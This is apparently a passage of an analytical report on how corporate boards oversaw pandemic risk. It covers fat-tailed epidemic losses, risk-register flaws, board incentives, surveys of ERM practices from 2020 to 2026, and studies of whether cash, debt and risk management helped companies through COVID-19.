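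*Tail risk of contagious diseases* randomly altered every death toll by up to 20%, 10,000 times over, and ξ always stayed above 1. However, the standard error of ξ is 0.52, so the usual 95% range extends down to about 0.6, where the average would be finite. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution, whose average is always finite, could explain them equally well. A power law adequately described the 21 deadliest epidemics but fitted worse than the log-normal once smaller ones were included.

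Corral is right that 72 epidemics are too few to settle the question, but the log-normal distribution would give a company little reassurance. Corral's fitted values imply an average of more than 20 million deaths per epidemic and a median below 100,000. In either case, most epidemics are small and a few very large ones cause most of the deaths. Madhav and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where 1.4% of outbreaks caused 68% of the deaths.

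This is a problem for a risk register, which usually has room for one loss figure per risk. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which Taleb co-wrote, argues that a single number poorly describes any quantity like this. The invented company's single figure is $800 million, but a mild pandemic might cost it $50 million and a severe one several billion. The average of past outbreaks is a bad guide to which it will face.

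Deaths are only a rough guide to business losses, though. COVID-19 killed a far smaller share of the world's population than the 1918 influenza did, and a company's losses depend heavily on whether it can stay open. The invented company needs to know how likely it is to lose more than $600 million, which neither a score of 5 nor an average shows.

### One cause, four entries

A register also makes a pandemic look smaller when it lists the effects as separate risks. Suppose the invented company leaves out Risk B and instead lists staff absence, the failure of a key supplier, a collapse in orders and the loss of bank credit, each with a 5% chance a year and a loss of $200 million. Each scores 2 × 4 = 8, the same as a plant breakdown, and the company could survive any one of them.

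If the four risks were independent, all of them would strike in the same year about once in 160,000 years (0.05⁴). But if a pandemic with a 1.5% chance of occurring each year would cause all four at once, the company faces an $800 million loss about once in 67 years. The expected losses and the individual scores both add up to $40 million a year in either case, so the board could not see the difference from either calculation.

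A real pandemic would not cause every loss with certainty, but the companies in Tapestry Networks' *Risk oversight in the wake of the pandemic* (2020) had made a similar mistake. The group met with audit committee chairs from large North American and European companies in September 2020. One chair admitted, "We were looking at the pandemic as a risk in isolation"; the company had not considered how it would affect the other activities the business relied on. Another pointed out that most large companies depend on small businesses, many of which were then close to collapse.

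Shared causes also weaken ordinary precautions. The dishwasher maker's second pump supplier protects it if a fire closes the first, but a pandemic could close both. A bank that would lend to one customer after a fire may refuse when all its customers need money in the same month.

### Known unknown, black swan or gray rhino?

People have used several labels for COVID-19, and the choice matters because each implies a different verdict on the boards that missed it.

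Peregrine, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, borrowed three categories from Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defense secretary. Known knowns are risks the board understands well. Peregrine put traditional business risks in this category, along with pandemics by April 2020. Known unknowns are gaps the board knows about, such as the potential for other disasters on that scale. Unknown unknowns are risks that no reasonable person would be aware of. Under this scheme, boards would plan most thoroughly for known knowns and somewhat less for known unknowns, and keep a basic plan for everything else.

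In 2019 a pandemic was a known unknown, because experts knew that one would come but not when or how bad it would be. Peregrine's scheme would therefore have given it less planning than the ordinary risks. This repeats the fault of the matrix, because a board would spend its effort on the risks it understands best, regardless of how much harm they could do, and would again put Risk A before Risk B.

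The term "black swan" comes from a 2007 book by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the co-author of the epidemic study. *Quantifying the Unexpected* (De Marzo, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2022) summarises a black swan as an event that is unexpected and unpredictable, has a great impact, and makes people look for explanations afterwards. COVID-19 does not meet the first criterion. In *Coronavirus is significant, but is it a true black swan event?*, McGillivray (2020) warned that treating the pandemic as astronomically rare would leave the world unprepared for the next one. Taleb told Bloomberg that it "was a white swan" and that companies had no excuse for being unprepared, according to Mothership's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020).

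De Marzo and colleagues tried to make the label measurable. An event qualifies if it is larger than any on record and exceeds the upper limit that past records imply. The crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 981 in 1974 qualifies because it killed 346 people, about twice as many as any earlier air disaster. Earlier crashes had implied a limit of around 200 deaths, but airlines had since introduced much larger aircraft. A pandemic would have to kill more than 5 billion people to qualify. This threshold is so high mostly because few pandemics are on record, and with so little data, almost no death toll would exceed the implied limit. The threshold also doesn't account for the closure of shops and offices, which surprised companies more than the deaths did.

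The writer Michele Wucker uses "gray rhino" to mean an obvious threat that people choose to ignore. The National's *To avoid the next pandemic you need to know the difference* applies the term to COVID-19, calling it a high-impact event that was always highly likely. This is fair over a century but less so over a director's time on the board, since the chance of such a pandemic in ten years is perhaps 7.5% to 26%. The threat was also easier to call obvious afterwards. According to Carnegie Council's *Move Over, Black Swan* (2016), Wucker's own top five gray rhinos that year included climate change and the fragmentation of the European Union, but no pandemic.

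"Known unknown" describes the pandemic most accurately. "Black swan" and "gray rhino" are more useful for describing companies. Tapestry Networks called the pandemic a black swan for companies that did not have it on their risk maps, and a gray rhino for those that had listed it without working out the consequences. Only the second use fits the term's original meaning, because Taleb did not intend "black swan" to cover a well-publicised danger that a company had overlooked.

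### Why neglect can pay

Wucker (2020) complained in *No, the coronavirus pandemic wasn't an 'unforeseen problem'* that the black swan label gives policymakers an excuse for failing to act. Executives and directors can use the same excuse, and several features of corporate life make it attractive.

Executives may leave before a rare disaster happens. A chief executive who runs the invented company for five years has about a 93% chance of leaving before Risk B occurs. Spending $10 million a year to prevent it would cut reported profits by $50 million over that time, probably without any visible benefit. Madhav and colleagues make the same point about governments, which prioritise frequent problems because the benefits of preparing for rare ones are often invisible. Some audit chairs in the Tapestry group doubted that investors would welcome spending on resilience, since spare capacity and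 cash reserves can reduce short-term returns. One chair countered that failing to invest costs five times as much.

Limited liability means shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. If Risk B happens, they lose $600 million, and lenders, suppliers and other creditors lose the other $200 million. The shareholders' expected loss is therefore $9 million a year, while the total expected loss is $12 million. Spending $10 million a year to remove the risk would save money overall, on average, but would leave the shareholders, who elect the board, worse off.

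The prospect of a bailout widens the gap. If shareholders expect an even chance of government aid that would limit their loss to $300 million, their expected loss falls to $6.75 million a year. A government is much more likely to rescue companies from a pandemic than from a fire at one factory, because so many fail together. The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan* reports Taleb's complaint that governments had declined "to spend pennies in January" and would now spend trillions. Companies that expect some of that money have less reason to pay for precautions themselves.

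Directors also look unlucky rather than careless if their company runs out of cash when the whole industry does. A company that prepares for a rare disaster will report lower profits than its rivals in almost every year, and its directors will have to explain why.

Some incentives favour preparing for rare disasters. Executives often have their jobs, reputations and much of their wealth tied to one company, so they may fear bankruptcy more than a shareholder who owns a hundred stocks does. A company that stays open while its rivals close can also take their customers. But many boards probably ignored pandemics without considering these incentives, because nobody brought the risk to them. The incentives matter more once a board knows about the risk and must decide whether to keep paying for protection every year.

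## What did boards change after 2020, and did it last?

By the middle of 2020, every board knew about the risk of pandemics, but it was unclear how much directors would change and whether they would keep the changes after the emergency. Several organisations surveyed directors in 2020 and 2021 about what they were doing differently. A yearly survey of US executives, which began in 2009, also allows a comparison of risk processes just before the pandemic with those of 2026.

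### The first year

Directors started by working more. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed more than 800 directors and executives about a year into the pandemic. Respondents reported spending nearly 20% more days on board work in 2020 than in 2019, and expected a further increase in 2021.

The Global Network of Director Institutes, a group of 22 directors' associations, got a much higher figure. Of the directors it surveyed between August and November 2020, 63% said their time commitment had risen by half or more, which implies an average increase of about 45%. The survey's answer options probably explain the difference. A director whose workload had grown by a fifth had to choose between "stayed the same" and "increased by half", so McKinsey's count of days is the better guide.

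Nearly every board in McKinsey's survey also changed how it worked. The most common changes were adopting remote collaboration tools and forming ad hoc crisis committees, which a board can dissolve after the emergency. Boards rarely changed their membership, partly because shareholders have to approve new directors, so it was mostly the same people working longer hours and meeting by video.

Boards also changed their agendas. Late in 2019, fewer than half of the people McKinsey surveyed said resilience, such as the ability to manage a downturn, was on their board's agenda. In 2020, it was nearly as common as the top topic, innovation and growth. But boards divided their meeting time among broad subjects, such as strategy, finance and risk management, much as they had before.

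When McKinsey asked which changes would outlast the pandemic, the most common answers were holding some meetings remotely (62%) and using more digital tools (50%), neither of which does much to prepare a company for a disaster. Boards in the survey met nine times on average in 2020. Spencer Stuart's 2025 averages for three groups of S&P 500 companies were between six and nine meetings, so there is little sign of a lasting increase, though the two surveys covered different companies.

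Interest in resilience began to fade before the pandemic ended. McKinsey's *The postpandemic board agenda* looks at the boards that had changed the most and, by their own account, handled the crisis well. The share of their directors who put resilience on the agenda for 2021 was 20 percentage points lower than for 2020. More of these directors planned to discuss geopolitical and macroeconomic risks (up 19 points), political risks (up 15) and climate risks (up 10).

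McKinsey considered this a sensible next step, because these risks test a company's resilience. It could also be a return to the old habit of listing threats by name, which protects a company only against the threats that someone thinks of. But an agenda shows only what directors discuss, and managers may have kept working on resilience after the board moved to other subjects.

### What audit committee chairs wanted

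In October and November 2020, the audit committee chairs of more than 100 large US companies met online to discuss enterprise risk management. According to Tapestry Networks' *Board oversight of enterprise risk management* (2020), many had concluded that resilience mattered more than preparing for particular risks. "Resilience is the end goal, not a heat map of risks," one said. Another suggested that boards ask whether the company was ready for people being unable to come to work, rather than whether it was ready for a pandemic.

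Some existing plans were designed for disruptions that were too small. One chair said a typical plan was to move work to Bangalore if the Mumbai office closed, which didn't help when the pandemic affected the whole world at once. At MD Anderson, a cancer hospital, staff worked through 72 scenarios in the early months of the pandemic and concluded that it affected every risk on their list.

The chairs wanted to hear about risk more often. One thought a board needed a proper discussion at least every quarter, and that 10 or 15 minutes was too short. A few described changes already under way. One company had created a committee of executives to which risk owners presented their plans, and another was trying to connect ERM with its strategic planning for the first time.

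In the middle of the pandemic, one chair said that their company still budgeted nothing for some risks because they were unlikely, even if they would be very costly. The chair said that a backup for every risk would be too expensive.

These were private discussions that Tapestry held with EY, which advises companies on risk. The published comments are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many chairs held a given view. Directors who join such a network may also take risk more seriously than most. The meetings are good evidence of what engaged directors thought boards should do, but much weaker evidence of what the average board did.

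### Directors' marks for themselves

Most directors thought their companies had coped well, which gave them less reason to change. In the Global Network of Director Institutes survey, 72% said their existing crisis plan had been effective, although only 14% had counted a pandemic among the top risks on the board's dashboard.

The same survey asked directors to pick, from a list of 19 areas of governance, the five in which the crisis would have the most significant long-term impact, and 26% picked improving their crisis plans. This doesn't show that just 26% thought their plans would need improving. If everyone had chosen five areas at random, each area would have been picked by about 26% of directors (5 ÷ 19). A director who badly wanted a new crisis plan could easily have picked five other areas, and 60% did pick a related one, adding broader risks to scenario planning.

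Other answers suggest that directors did intend to change. Two-thirds said their board would add a broader set of risks to the dashboard it receives, and only 10% said it would do nothing differently. A smaller share, 47%, agreed that their board had already turned the lessons of the crisis into a playbook for the next one.

The accounting firm PwC's *2020 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (Loop, DeNicola and Malone, 2020) provides better evidence of complacency. Only 37% of directors thought their board had a strong understanding of the company's crisis management plan, yet 99% said that companies had done a good or excellent job of dealing with interruptions to their internal operations, and 96% said the same about supply chains. The sample was 693 directors of public companies, three-quarters of which had revenues above $1 billion (Loop, 2020, *Pandemic Tests Boards' Crisis Management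 Skills*).

Directors who have not studied the plan can see that the company came through, but they cannot tell whether this was because of the plan, because managers improvised well or because the government helped. If they credit the plan anyway, they have little reason to revise it. The director institutes warned that public support may have given many organisations "a false sense of security".

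### Before and after, in one survey

*The State of Risk Oversight* is the best evidence of what lasted, because surveys taken during the pandemic can't show what happened later. North Carolina State University's ERM Initiative and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants, have produced it since 2009. They ask executives, many of them finance chiefs, to describe risk management at their own organisations, which include companies of all sizes, government agencies and charities.

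The baseline is the 2020 edition, by Beasley and colleagues, which came out in April 2020 with a foreword about COVID-19 but uses answers from autumn 2019. The later figures in the table come from Beasley and colleagues for 2021 to 2025 and from AICPA's *Rising Risk Complexity Outpaces Organizations' Strategic Readiness* (2026). "Mature" and "robust" are the top two of five grades that executives can give their organisation's risk oversight. "Complete ERM" means a formal process that covers the whole organisation.

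| Year of publication | Mature or robust, all | Mature or robust, large organisations | Mature or robust, public companies | Complete ERM, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (before COVID-19) | 24% | 41% | 40% | 30% |
| 2021 | 28% | 43% | 50% | 35% |
| 2022 | 29% | 43% | 45% | 33% |
| 2023 | 29% | 47% | 48% | 34% |
| 2024 | 30% | 41% | 34% | 37% |
| 2025 | 32% | 47% | 52% | 35% |
| 2026 | 30% | – | – | – |

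Across all organisations, the share with mature or robust oversight rose by four percentage points in the first year and has stayed between 28% and 32% since. About seven in ten executives still give their organisation one of the three lower grades. Among public companies, the share jumped to 50%, fell to 34% in 2024 and reached 52% in 2025.

The share of companies with complete ERM rose 14 points in the three years after the financial crisis, from 9% in 2009 to 23% in 2012. It rose another seven points over the next eight years, to 30%, and five points in the five years after that, which included the pandemic. Growth is easier from a low starting point, but the pandemic does not seem to have made companies adopt ERM any faster than they had since 2012.

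Several basic practices hardly changed at all:

| Practice | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board delegates risk oversight to a committee (public companies) | 83% | 82% | – |
| Board receives a formal report on top risks at least once a year (public companies) | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Board formally discusses top risks alongside strategy (all) | 24% | 26% | 23% |
| Organisation keeps a company-wide list of risks (all) | 44% | 45% | 43% |
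| Organisation updates its list of risks at least once a year (all) | 74% | 79% | 73% |

The figures in the first two rows had little room to rise. The third had more room, and its result is disappointing because connecting risk with strategy was the main purpose of COSO's 2017 revision and one of the lessons the audit chairs drew from the pandemic. In about three-quarters of organisations, the board still does little to connect the two. The chairs' wish for quarterly reports has been only partly met. In 2024, 42% of public companies that gave their boards a formal report on top risks did so only once a year.

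### What the numbers can bear

Each year the ERM Initiative invites AICPA members to take part in its survey, and those who respond make up the sample: 563 in 2020, 377 in 2024, 273 in 2025 and 331 in 2026. Because the survey does not follow the same organisations over time, a change in the results can mean that organisations changed or that different ones responded.

The sample mix clearly affected the 2024 figure. Large organisations (revenues above $1 billion) made up 27% of the sample in 2020 and 39% in 2024. They are much more likely to rate their oversight as mature, so including more of them raises the average even if no organisation has improved. With the 2020 mix, the 2024 figure would have been about 28% instead of 30%, and a third of the apparent progress would disappear. In 2025, however, large organisations were back to 28% of the sample and the figure was 32%, so the mix cannot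 explain the whole increase.

The baseline may also have been unusually low. Beasley and colleagues noted that perceived maturity had fallen for two years before the pandemic. Between the 2019 and 2020 editions, the share of organisations with a chief risk officer dropped from 50% to 42%, and the share with a risk committee of executives from 65% to 55%. The 2020 sample probably happened to include fewer organisations that had them, since it is unlikely that so many abolished these posts and committees in a single calm year.

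Whether chief risk officers became more common depends on the starting year. Their prevalence rose from 42% in 2020 to 48% in 2024, but it was slightly lower in 2024 than in 2019. Complete enterprise risk management (ERM) became more common even when measured from 2019, rising from 31% that year to 37% in 2024.

The public company figures are too erratic to support any conclusion. The sample had 99 public companies in 2024 and only 61 in 2025, when a single company could move the result by 1.6 points. Even if these had been random samples, the margin of error would have been about 9 points in 2024 and 13 points in 2025. Between those years, the share of public companies with mature or robust oversight rose from 34% to 52%, while the share with complete ERM fell from 63% to 56%. Companies are unlikely to have improved their oversight that much while cutting back the process behind it.

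The ratings are also self-reported by executives. Beasley and colleagues warn that people who chose to respond may differ from those who did not, and that many respondents work in financial reporting and may not run risk management. Chief risk officers, who were in effect rating their own work, made up 20% of respondents in 2024 and 14% in 2025.

Executives may also have raised their standards. An executive who called a process mature in 2019 might have called the same process "evolving" in 2021, after watching it fail, and the survey would then understate real progress. The share of organisations that reported a significant operational surprise in the previous five years rose from 66% in 2020 to 82% in 2021, which gives some reason to think this happened. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Risk response often doesn’t match the threat or the opportunity*, the share that saw risks growing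 in volume and complexity rose from 61% to 69% between 2025 and 2026, while the share with mature oversight fell from 32% to 30%.

But higher standards can't explain why the second table is so flat. An organisation either keeps a company-wide list of risks or it does not, and an executive's expectations should not affect the answer much. (The list itself may have improved, which none of these questions would detect.)

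### Slow progress or a reaction that faded?

The evidence can be read as showing that companies have been improving slowly for years and still are. Every survey since 2020 has put mature oversight above the baseline, and complete ERM has grown at roughly its earlier pace. KPMG's *2025 Audit Committee Survey Insights* (2025), which surveyed a different group, similarly found that companies with sophisticated risk management were increasing in number but still a minority.

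Others might conclude that boards became more active only briefly. Crisis committees were designed to be temporary, and the boards that had taken resilience most seriously later gave it lower priority. In the executive survey, the share of financial services organisations with complete enterprise risk management had risen from 43% to 60% by 2021, but fell to 40% by 2023. The fall in public companies' ratings to 34% in 2024 seemed to fit the same pattern.

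Companies' formal processes are better described as improving slowly. The 2025 rebound removed the strongest evidence that public companies had slipped back. The rise and fall among financial firms was too fast to reflect real change, since an organisation that has built a complete risk process is unlikely to lose it within two years. The progress is small, though, and largely continues an older trend, so little of it can be attributed to the pandemic.

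Boardroom behavior looks more like a passing reaction. Directors spent more time and talked more about resilience because they were in an emergency. They reasonably changed topics as new threats arose, so the extra attention did not go to rare disasters in particular.

Later surveys of directors seem more encouraging. *Sharper assurance better judgement*, from the British accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that 84% of directors had strengthened their scenario planning over the past five years. *Remaking risk oversight* (2026), a survey by Corporate Board Member with EY, found that 60% of 157 directors had given risk more time on the full board's agenda since 2024, and only 14% reported no material change.

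In the second survey, just 22% had made more use of scenario planning, but the two surveys should be compared with care. They cover different periods, so most boards could have done that work before 2024. Directors can also easily agree that they "strengthened" something, but to tick an item on a list they have to remember doing it. When Beasley and colleagues asked executives in 2024 whether their organisation would increase its use of formal scenario planning, only 19% chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale.

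For rare disasters, the most relevant question in the executive survey is probably whether the risk process gets leaders to think about risks at least five to ten years away. In 2024, 22% of organisations did this to a large extent, and the AICPA figure for 2026 is also 22%. Peregrine had written on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that evaluating risk after the pandemic might "require more imagination", but the process in most organisations still doesn't encourage much of it.

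In 2024, 39% of executives believed that significant changes to their organisation's business continuity and crisis management were mostly or extensively warranted, and a year later 33% did. These results contrast sharply with the near-perfect marks of 2020, although directors gave those marks and executives answered this question. In 2025, executives most often named competing priorities and a lack of resources as barriers to ERM, at 41% each. Directors still lack information. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026), from the US association of directors, found a gap between how boards discuss risk and what they need to know about resilience, six years after the audit chairs had asked for better reports.

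### The risk committee that mostly did not arrive

Peregrine expected the board's risk committee to become more important, perhaps as important as the audit committee. Around the end of 2020, the head of WomenCorporateDirectors, a network of women who serve on boards, said many companies were choosing to form dedicated committees, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *WomenCorporateDirectors Explores Important Changes Required to Meet Increasingly Complex Risk Climate*.

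Few companies seem to have followed through by creating a risk committee. In 2025, nearly half of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the US stock market, had three or fewer board committees. The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition* (2025) notes that these are typically the required committees for audit, pay and nominations, so few of these companies are likely to have a risk committee. About three-quarters of the larger companies in the S&P 500 had at least four committees, but the fourth may deal with finance, technology or another subject instead of risk.

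Oversight of cybersecurity is a useful test, because it was a growing risk that boards had to assign to someone. EY followed what a group of companies disclosed about it in their filings:

| Who oversees cybersecurity | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee | 61% | 67% | 72% | 81% |
| Risk committee | 9% | 10% | 11% | 13% |

Between 2020 and 2024, the audit committee's share rose 14 percentage points and the risk committee's rose three. With 79 companies in the 2024 group, three points is two or three companies. Some of both increases may reflect fuller disclosure, since part of this information became mandatory, but that would not explain why the audit committee's share rose so much more.

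The best figures for Peregrine come from the executive survey. Among public companies whose boards delegate risk oversight, the share that gave it to a risk committee rose from 36% in 2024 to 45% in 2025, while the audit committee's share fell from 53% to 51%. But the 2025 figure covers at most 61 companies, including financial firms, where risk committees were already common before the pandemic. Among boards that delegated risk oversight in 2025, 60% of those at financial services organisations of all kinds used a risk committee, compared with 14% at non-profits, which have no such tradition.

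Boards had practical reasons not to add a risk committee. A director quoted in KPMG's *Risk oversight reassessing board committee structure* pointed out that its members would often be the same people who sat on the audit committee. The board would also have to decide how to divide the work between the two, and if the committees had to meet at the same time, no director could serve on both. This is a real constraint for a typical large board, which has ten or 11 directors.

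There was also a disagreement of principle about whether the full board or a committee should oversee risk. Oliver Wyman's *A new chapter begins* argued in 2021 that decisions about strategy and risk need every director and cannot be left to a committee. One audit chair in the Tapestry Networks meetings agreed. Another replied that most of their companies were moving ERM back to the audit committee, which was better equipped to dig into the details. A third praised a company whose separate finance and risk committee spent more meaningful time on the subject. This director had recommended the model to other boards, met "reasonable pushback" and planned to use the pandemic to make the case again.

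Some boards have since created new committees. Lucid Diagnostics, a medical testing company, has one for quality, compliance and technology that supports the audit committee on most non-financial risks, as a director explained in Corporate Board Member's *Boards Are Spending More Time On Risk*. But in the magazine's 2026 survey, only 14% of directors said their board had set up a committee or subcommittee in the previous two years for specific risks such as cyber attacks, geopolitics and AI. More than four times as many said the full board was spending more time on risk.

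Peregrine's forecast of parity was therefore wrong for most companies outside finance, although he had hedged it. Boards responded to growing risk by giving the audit committee more work and spending more time on risk in full board meetings. His safer prediction in the same article, that boards would "most likely enhance" their oversight of ERM, only just came true.

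## Did risk oversight help companies through the pandemic?

Few boards reorganised their oversight, which matters only if oversight helps in a disaster. Practitioners usually say it does. FM magazine's *Risk governance* (2021) cites a white paper by WomenCorporateDirectors and the Santa Fe Group, an advisory firm, which claims that businesses with a strategic approach to risk management adapted better in 2020. Directors also rated their own companies highly, but neither source shows why a company did well.

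There are at least three possible reasons why a company came through the pandemic well. It may have had a good formal risk process, with a risk register, a chief risk officer and regular reports to the board. It may have had plenty of cash and little debt. Or it may have been lucky in its industry. A video-conferencing company with no risk register would have had a better 2020 than a cruise line with an excellent one, so a fair test of the risk process has to compare companies that were otherwise similar.

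### The luck of the industry

What a company sold strongly affected how its shares performed. Davis and colleagues found that bad news about the virus hurt the shares of companies that depended on travel and helped those in e-commerce. *How Valuable Is Financial Flexibility when Revenue Stops?* (Fahlenbrach, Rageth and Stulz, 2020) reports that the 20 worst-hit US industries had a median share-price fall of 53.2% between 3 February and 23 March 2020, at least 15 percentage points worse than the average company. Those industries averaged 33.9 on an index of how much an industry depends on close contact between people, compared with 16.4 for the industries that did worst after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

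Companies that did well in one wave of the virus also tended to do well in later waves. This suggests that lasting features of the business mattered more than anything managers learned during the pandemic.

A company's industry is partly its board's choice, since boards approve decisions to enter or leave a business. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found some evidence that conglomerates operating in both exposed and less exposed industries did better than single-business companies in exposed ones. But so few companies had named pandemic risk that hardly any can have diversified because of it.

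### Cash and debt

A company whose revenue stops still owes rent, interest and at least some wages. If it has enough cash, it can cover these until revenue returns. Otherwise it has to borrow when lenders are nervous, sell assets cheaply or close.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues estimated how much financial flexibility helped share prices by studying 1,857 US companies, excluding financial firms and utilities. They compared companies within the same industry and adjusted for size, profitability and other characteristics. Their "flexible" company had more cash than three-quarters of the sample and less short-term and long-term debt than three-quarters of it, while their inflexible company was the reverse. The flexible company's shares fell 9.7 percentage points less than the inflexible company's, during a period when shares fell 37.8% on average.

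As expected, cash mattered most where revenue stopped most abruptly. In industries that depended on close contact, moving from the bottom quarter of cash holdings to the top quarter came with an extra 7 to 9 points, depending on how the researchers classified industries.

Debt may have hurt share prices simply because it magnifies shareholders' losses, even when a company isn't short of money. Suppose two companies each own assets worth $100 million, and one of them owes $50 million. If each company's assets lose $20 million in value, shareholders in the debt-free company lose 20% and shareholders in the other lose 40%. Debt should also have made indebted companies' shares rise faster in the recovery, yet at the end of August 2020 the most flexible companies were still 9.9% ahead of the rest. Exposed companies with more cash also reported higher operating profits relative to their assets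 in the first half of the year, so the advantage extended beyond share prices.

Ding, Levine and colleagues (2021) reached similar conclusions in *Corporate immunity to the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers 6,744 companies in 61 economies. They measured how much each company's shares moved between January and 22 May 2020 in the weeks when confirmed cases grew quickly in its home economy, and tested whether characteristics the company had before 2020 changed that reaction. The method removes the effects of anything that influenced a whole economy or industry in a given week, such as a national lockdown or a collapse in air travel.

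The effect of cash is the estimated coefficient multiplied by one standard deviation of cash holdings (18.6% of assets) and by the average weekly growth in cases.

1.852 × 0.186 × 0.725 ≈ 0.25 percentage points a week

Over the 14 weeks from mid-February, this adds up to 3.5 points. Ding and colleagues give the totals for cash and debt, and the other figures in the table are calculated the same way from their weekly estimates.

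| One standard deviation more of | Effect on share returns over 14 weeks |
|---|---|
| Cash | +3.5 points |
| Unused credit lines | +1.2 points |
| Debt | −3.25 points |
| Customers in hard-hit countries | −4.9 points |
| Suppliers in hard-hit countries | −2.0 points |
| Defences against a takeover | −1.8 points |
| Independent directors | No significant effect |

The location of a company's customers mattered more than its cash. Takeover defences, which make it harder for shareholders to remove executives, had a negative effect, which suggests that corporate governance made some difference. The board itself did not seem to make a difference. A larger board appeared to help at first, but the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. How companies paid their executives had no significant effect either.

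This is weaker evidence against risk oversight than it looks. The number of independent directors doesn't measure how much a board oversees risk, since a board with ten of them might hardly ever discuss it. Ding and colleagues had no measure of ERM or of risk committees.

Of the factors in these studies, dividends and share buybacks come closest to a decision boards make about risk, because they reduce the cash available in an emergency. Yet Fahlenbrach and colleagues found no significant relation between past payouts and share prices in the crash. The companies that paid out the most included some with more cash than long-term debt, such as Apple, but also the restaurant chain Denny's, which had almost no cash and long-term debt equal to 88.5% of its assets. The researchers calculated that the quarter of companies with the highest payouts could, on average, have repaid all their long-term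 debt by making no payouts for three years, which would have improved their returns in the crash by about 5 percentage points. A board can deliberately hold cash to prepare for a disaster, but neither study shows how many boards had done so.

### Testing the risk process directly

Direct tests of ERM in the pandemic are fewer and weaker. The most relevant is Fung (2024), in *Does Enterprise Risk Management Enhance Insurers’ Resilience?*, which covers 413 listed insurers in 62 jurisdictions from 2017 to 2022. Fung read their annual statements and gave each insurer one point for each of six practices:

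- It has a CRO.
- It has a risk committee.
- It assesses its risks at least twice a year.
- It reports the results to the board at least twice a year.
- It assesses risks in each business unit as well as for the whole firm.
- It uses both numerical and qualitative methods.

The median score was 2, and Fung called an insurer's ERM sophisticated if it scored 3 or more. The pandemic reduced return on equity (annual profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) by 1.4 percentage points at insurers with sophisticated ERM and 2.1 points at the others. Return on assets fell by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively.

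A reduction of a third in the damage would be well worth having, but the gap of 0.7 points may be due to chance. Fung's simple comparison of the years before and after the start of the pandemic implies a standard error of about 0.5 points for the whole sample. Splitting the insurers into two halves and comparing their declines roughly doubles that, to 1 point, which is more than the gap itself. (Fung's full model adjusts for more factors and may be more precise, so this is only a rough check.)

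Fung also suggests that insurers with more sophisticated ERM coped better partly because ERM leads companies to borrow less. In this sample, however, insurers with higher ERM scores had less capital and less cash relative to their assets, probably because they were larger. Spare capital and cash are therefore less likely to explain why these insurers coped better, but the finding also weakens one reason for expecting ERM to help.

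The score is also limited because it reflects what insurers wrote about their risk process. A committee that meets twice a year to approve a slide deck earns the same point as one that tells management to redo its work. The publisher, the Society of Actuaries, represents a profession that does much of insurers' risk management.

Other direct evidence is mixed. Sonia, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Management Committee in Addressing Bank Credit Risk*, found lower credit risk at banks whose risk committees had independent directors, an independent chair and active members. The committee's influence depended on how much capital the bank had, so even in this study it is hard to separate the effect of oversight from that of spare capital. Banks also deal with credit risk every day, and a committee that is good at judging loans may not help when a pandemic closes the bank's offices.

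Azizah, Arsawan and Diah studied what companies in an emerging market disclosed about risk management in *Investigating Risk Management Toward Sustainable Performance*. They found that companies with risk management performed better in general, but that it had no significant effect on their performance during COVID-19. They concluded that risk management may improve performance without solving the problems of a pandemic. The null result could also come from a poor measure, because disclosure is a weak guide to what a company does.

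Experience of an earlier outbreak may have prepared companies better than formal risk processes did. Tarek Hassan and colleagues studied the conference calls in which executives discuss results with investors, according to a summary by the Stockholm School of Economics. During COVID-19, companies that had already been through an outbreak such as SARS or swine flu gave a less gloomy outlook in these calls than companies that had not. They may have had better plans or just been calmer about a familiar problem.

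### Cautious boards and other problems

The greatest difficulty is that companies do not adopt enterprise risk management (ERM) at random. Suppose that half of all boards are cautious, and that 80% of the cautious boards adopt ERM but only 20% of the others do. Suppose also that ERM has no effect on losses in a pandemic, but that companies with cautious boards lose 30% of their value, because they hold more cash, while the rest lose 40%. Companies with ERM would still lose an average of 32%, and companies without it 38%, so a simple comparison would make ERM appear to reduce losses by six percentage points.

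Researchers can compare companies that held equal amounts of cash, but this may understate the effect of enterprise risk management (ERM). If a board kept cash because of its ERM process, the cash is part of the benefit of ERM, and adjusting for it hides that part. Without the adjustment, however, the estimate exaggerates the effect. To choose between the two methods, a researcher would need to know why each company held the cash.

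Company insiders may not be able to separate the effects of risk management and liquidity either. The Risk Institute (2020), at Ohio State University, surveyed risk executives at about 80 firms. Most said they had handled the crisis well, and credited both strong risk management and strong liquidity.

Research on whether corporate responsibility helped companies through the pandemic has produced conflicting results. Ding and colleagues found that companies with higher scores for social and environmental responsibility held up better. Cardillo (2022), in *COVID-19, ESG investing, and the resilience of more sustainable stocks*, found the same for 1,204 European companies, but reported that larger holdings of cash and liquid assets helped them do so. IR Magazine's *Does CSR matter in a crisis?* describes a study of 1,750 US companies that found no link in either the crash or the recovery. These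 researchers had data on thousands of companies and ready-made scores and still disagreed, so a few studies of enterprise risk management (ERM) are unlikely to settle whether risk oversight helped.

Company size also makes the effect of ERM hard to isolate. Cao and Ren (2022), in *Machine learning shows that the Covid-19 pandemic is impacting U.S. public companies*, analysed filings from 4,404 companies and found that the pandemic's shock to their risks tended to hurt smaller ones more. Large companies are also much more likely to have mature ERM, so researchers can easily credit ERM with advantages that come from size, such as easier borrowing.

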